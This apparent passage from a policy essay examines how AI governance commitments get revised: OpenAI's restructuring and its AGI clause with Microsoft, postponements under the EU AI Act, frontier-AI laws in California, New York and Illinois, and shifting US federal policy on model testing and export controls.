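In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan under which the nonprofit would have given up control in return for shares. The company said it again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted ordinary shares. In 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but could halve the total if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year.

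Outsiders then stopped part of the change. In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The restructuring completed that October removed the caps on returns and left the nonprofit with about 26% of the company, Microsoft with about 27%, and employees and other investors with the rest. The nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors.

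Growth created the pressure to revise the structure, and state officials limited the changes. The nonprofit kept formal control, but nobody has tested that control since 2023. A board that tried to overrule management today would face employees and investors with far more at stake than they had then.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft contained something close to a written revision rule. Microsoft had rights only to technology OpenAI developed before AGI, which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when it had achieved AGI. The clause protected the nonprofit's mission by keeping a commercial partner from owning the most important technology.

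| Date | Who decides that AGI has arrived | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| **2019** | OpenAI's board | Microsoft has no rights to the new technology |
| **October 2025** | OpenAI declares it, and an independent panel of experts has to confirm it | OpenAI stops sharing revenue, but Microsoft keeps its rights to models and products until 2032 |
| **April 2026** | No longer affects the payments | OpenAI shares revenue until 2030, up to a cap, however far its technology advances |

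In December 2024 *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that the two companies had also agreed on a financial test for AGI, the ability to generate at least $100 billion in profits. This test would have made the decision less arbitrary, but profit is an odd measure of whether a machine can do most human work.

As OpenAI prospered, Microsoft had more reason to negotiate the removal of the clause. If Microsoft's rights were worth $1 billion a year and the board had a 5% chance of declaring AGI in any given year, Microsoft's expected loss over the next year would have been $50 million. If the rights were worth $30 billion a year, the expected loss would have been $1.5 billion. Microsoft got its opportunity to negotiate when OpenAI needed its consent to restructure. The companies presented the 2026 amendment as a way to simplify the partnership.

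The AGI clause shows that a rule change agreed in advance can fail. Greif and Laitin count such changes as part of the original equilibrium. But it was unclear what would count as AGI, one party could declare it, and the amount at stake kept rising, so the parties removed most of the clause before it was triggered. Anthropic's thresholds were ambiguous too. When nobody can yet measure whether a trigger has been met, the parties have reason to renegotiate it as it comes closer.

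### Europe changes its timetable

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Companies comply because of fines, which can reach 7% of worldwide turnover for banned uses of AI. The Act also provides for its own revision. Every year the European Commission must consider whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. It must report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. It can also adjust the amount of computing power above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk, unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

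The first large revision came from outside these reviews. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, as part of a wider package to simplify digital law. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the main date from August 2026 to December 2027, and the date for AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. They also agreed to add a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

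The Commission's main stated reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. It also wanted to reduce the burden on European businesses, which had been lobbying for a delay. The lateness was partly a result of the Act's design, since legislators had set a date for duties that depended on standards that did not yet exist. The concern about competitiveness was broader and came mostly from outside the Act.

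These rules could not have eroded through use, because nobody had yet had to follow them. That also made them easy to postpone. Nobody was used to benefiting from them, while the companies that expected the costs were already organised. Thatcher similarly cut a British pension when few people were drawing it. The duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, were not postponed.

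### The American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. It also protects whistleblowers and requires companies to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed this one a year later.

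California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that will become outdated as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need only a ninth of that in two years and fall outside the law. Legislators expected this, so from January 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions. The legislature can ignore these recommendations, whereas in Europe the Commission can change the corresponding threshold itself.

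SB 53 may also weaken the promises it enforces. A company that breaks its own published framework now faces a fine of up to $1 million, so it has a reason to publish a less demanding one. Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy eight weeks after the law took effect, but the timing may be a coincidence, since Anthropic did not cite the law as a reason and keeps a separate document for legal compliance. Researchers could test for this effect by comparing how many specific, testable promises each company's framework contained before and after 2026.

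New York's legislature passed a stricter law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers amend it to follow California's approach, which she presented as a common benchmark for the two states. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, but it requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. Here too, the main revision came before the law took effect, and industry lobbying probably contributed to it.

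Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles the other two laws but also requires annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), described this as the first such requirement in any state.

The spread of AI laws from California to New York and Illinois appears to reinforce them, since each new law costs companies less when they already comply with a similar one, but it also gives companies a stronger reason to ask Congress for a single national law that overrides the rest. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against blocking state AI laws, and in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court. Amodei argues that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further. If Congress instead barred states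 from going further, the spread of state laws would have helped bring about their end.

### Voluntary testing backed by export controls

In the United States, a change of government has affected AI governance more than any gradual process. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order requiring companies to report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, and his administration described Biden's policies as barriers to innovation. The reporting rule ended because the president changed, not because it had gradually weakened, and an executive order lasts only as long as presidents want it to.

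Trump's policy then changed while he was still in office. In June 2026 he ordered a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. An October analysis on the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concluded that the result was licensing in practice.

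The withdrawal probably changed what keeps companies in the voluntary framework. Suppose that a company would lose 10 from a launch delayed by early access, and 40 from a forced withdrawal. It then does better to cooperate if refusing would raise the chance of a withdrawal by more than 25 percentage points. Before June, companies could reasonably have put that increase near zero. Now they know that the government can force a withdrawal and has done so. The first forced withdrawal therefore made later cooperation more likely, although a court ruling or a new president could remove the threat.

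Lawfare's description of the effect seems right, but a normal licensing system has published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. *The Information* reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without its text, outsiders cannot tell whether it has a rule for revision or whether companies are following it.

On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies also signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It leaves room for later federal legislation, according to *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026). The vice president presented it as part of the administration's preference for working with AI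 companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, more critically summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". After June, the companies had a practical reason, as well as a moral one, to keep the government content.

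In February 2026 Anthropic cited a political climate hostile to regulation as a reason to rewrite its policy. Within months the government was holding back models, and by the end of the year pressure for new restrictions was building as power in Congress was about to change hands. If the climate had been the main obstacle, Anthropic might now be expected to restore some of its earlier promises. It hasn't, though it has had little time. As of October, it planned to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

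Anthropic's next training run is also due to begin in January. What the company does after that could help separate the explanations. If it drops the 14-day wait soon after a rival catches up, competition is the more likely cause. If it drops the wait while still comfortably ahead, with higher revenue and shareholders asking about growth, its own success is more likely.
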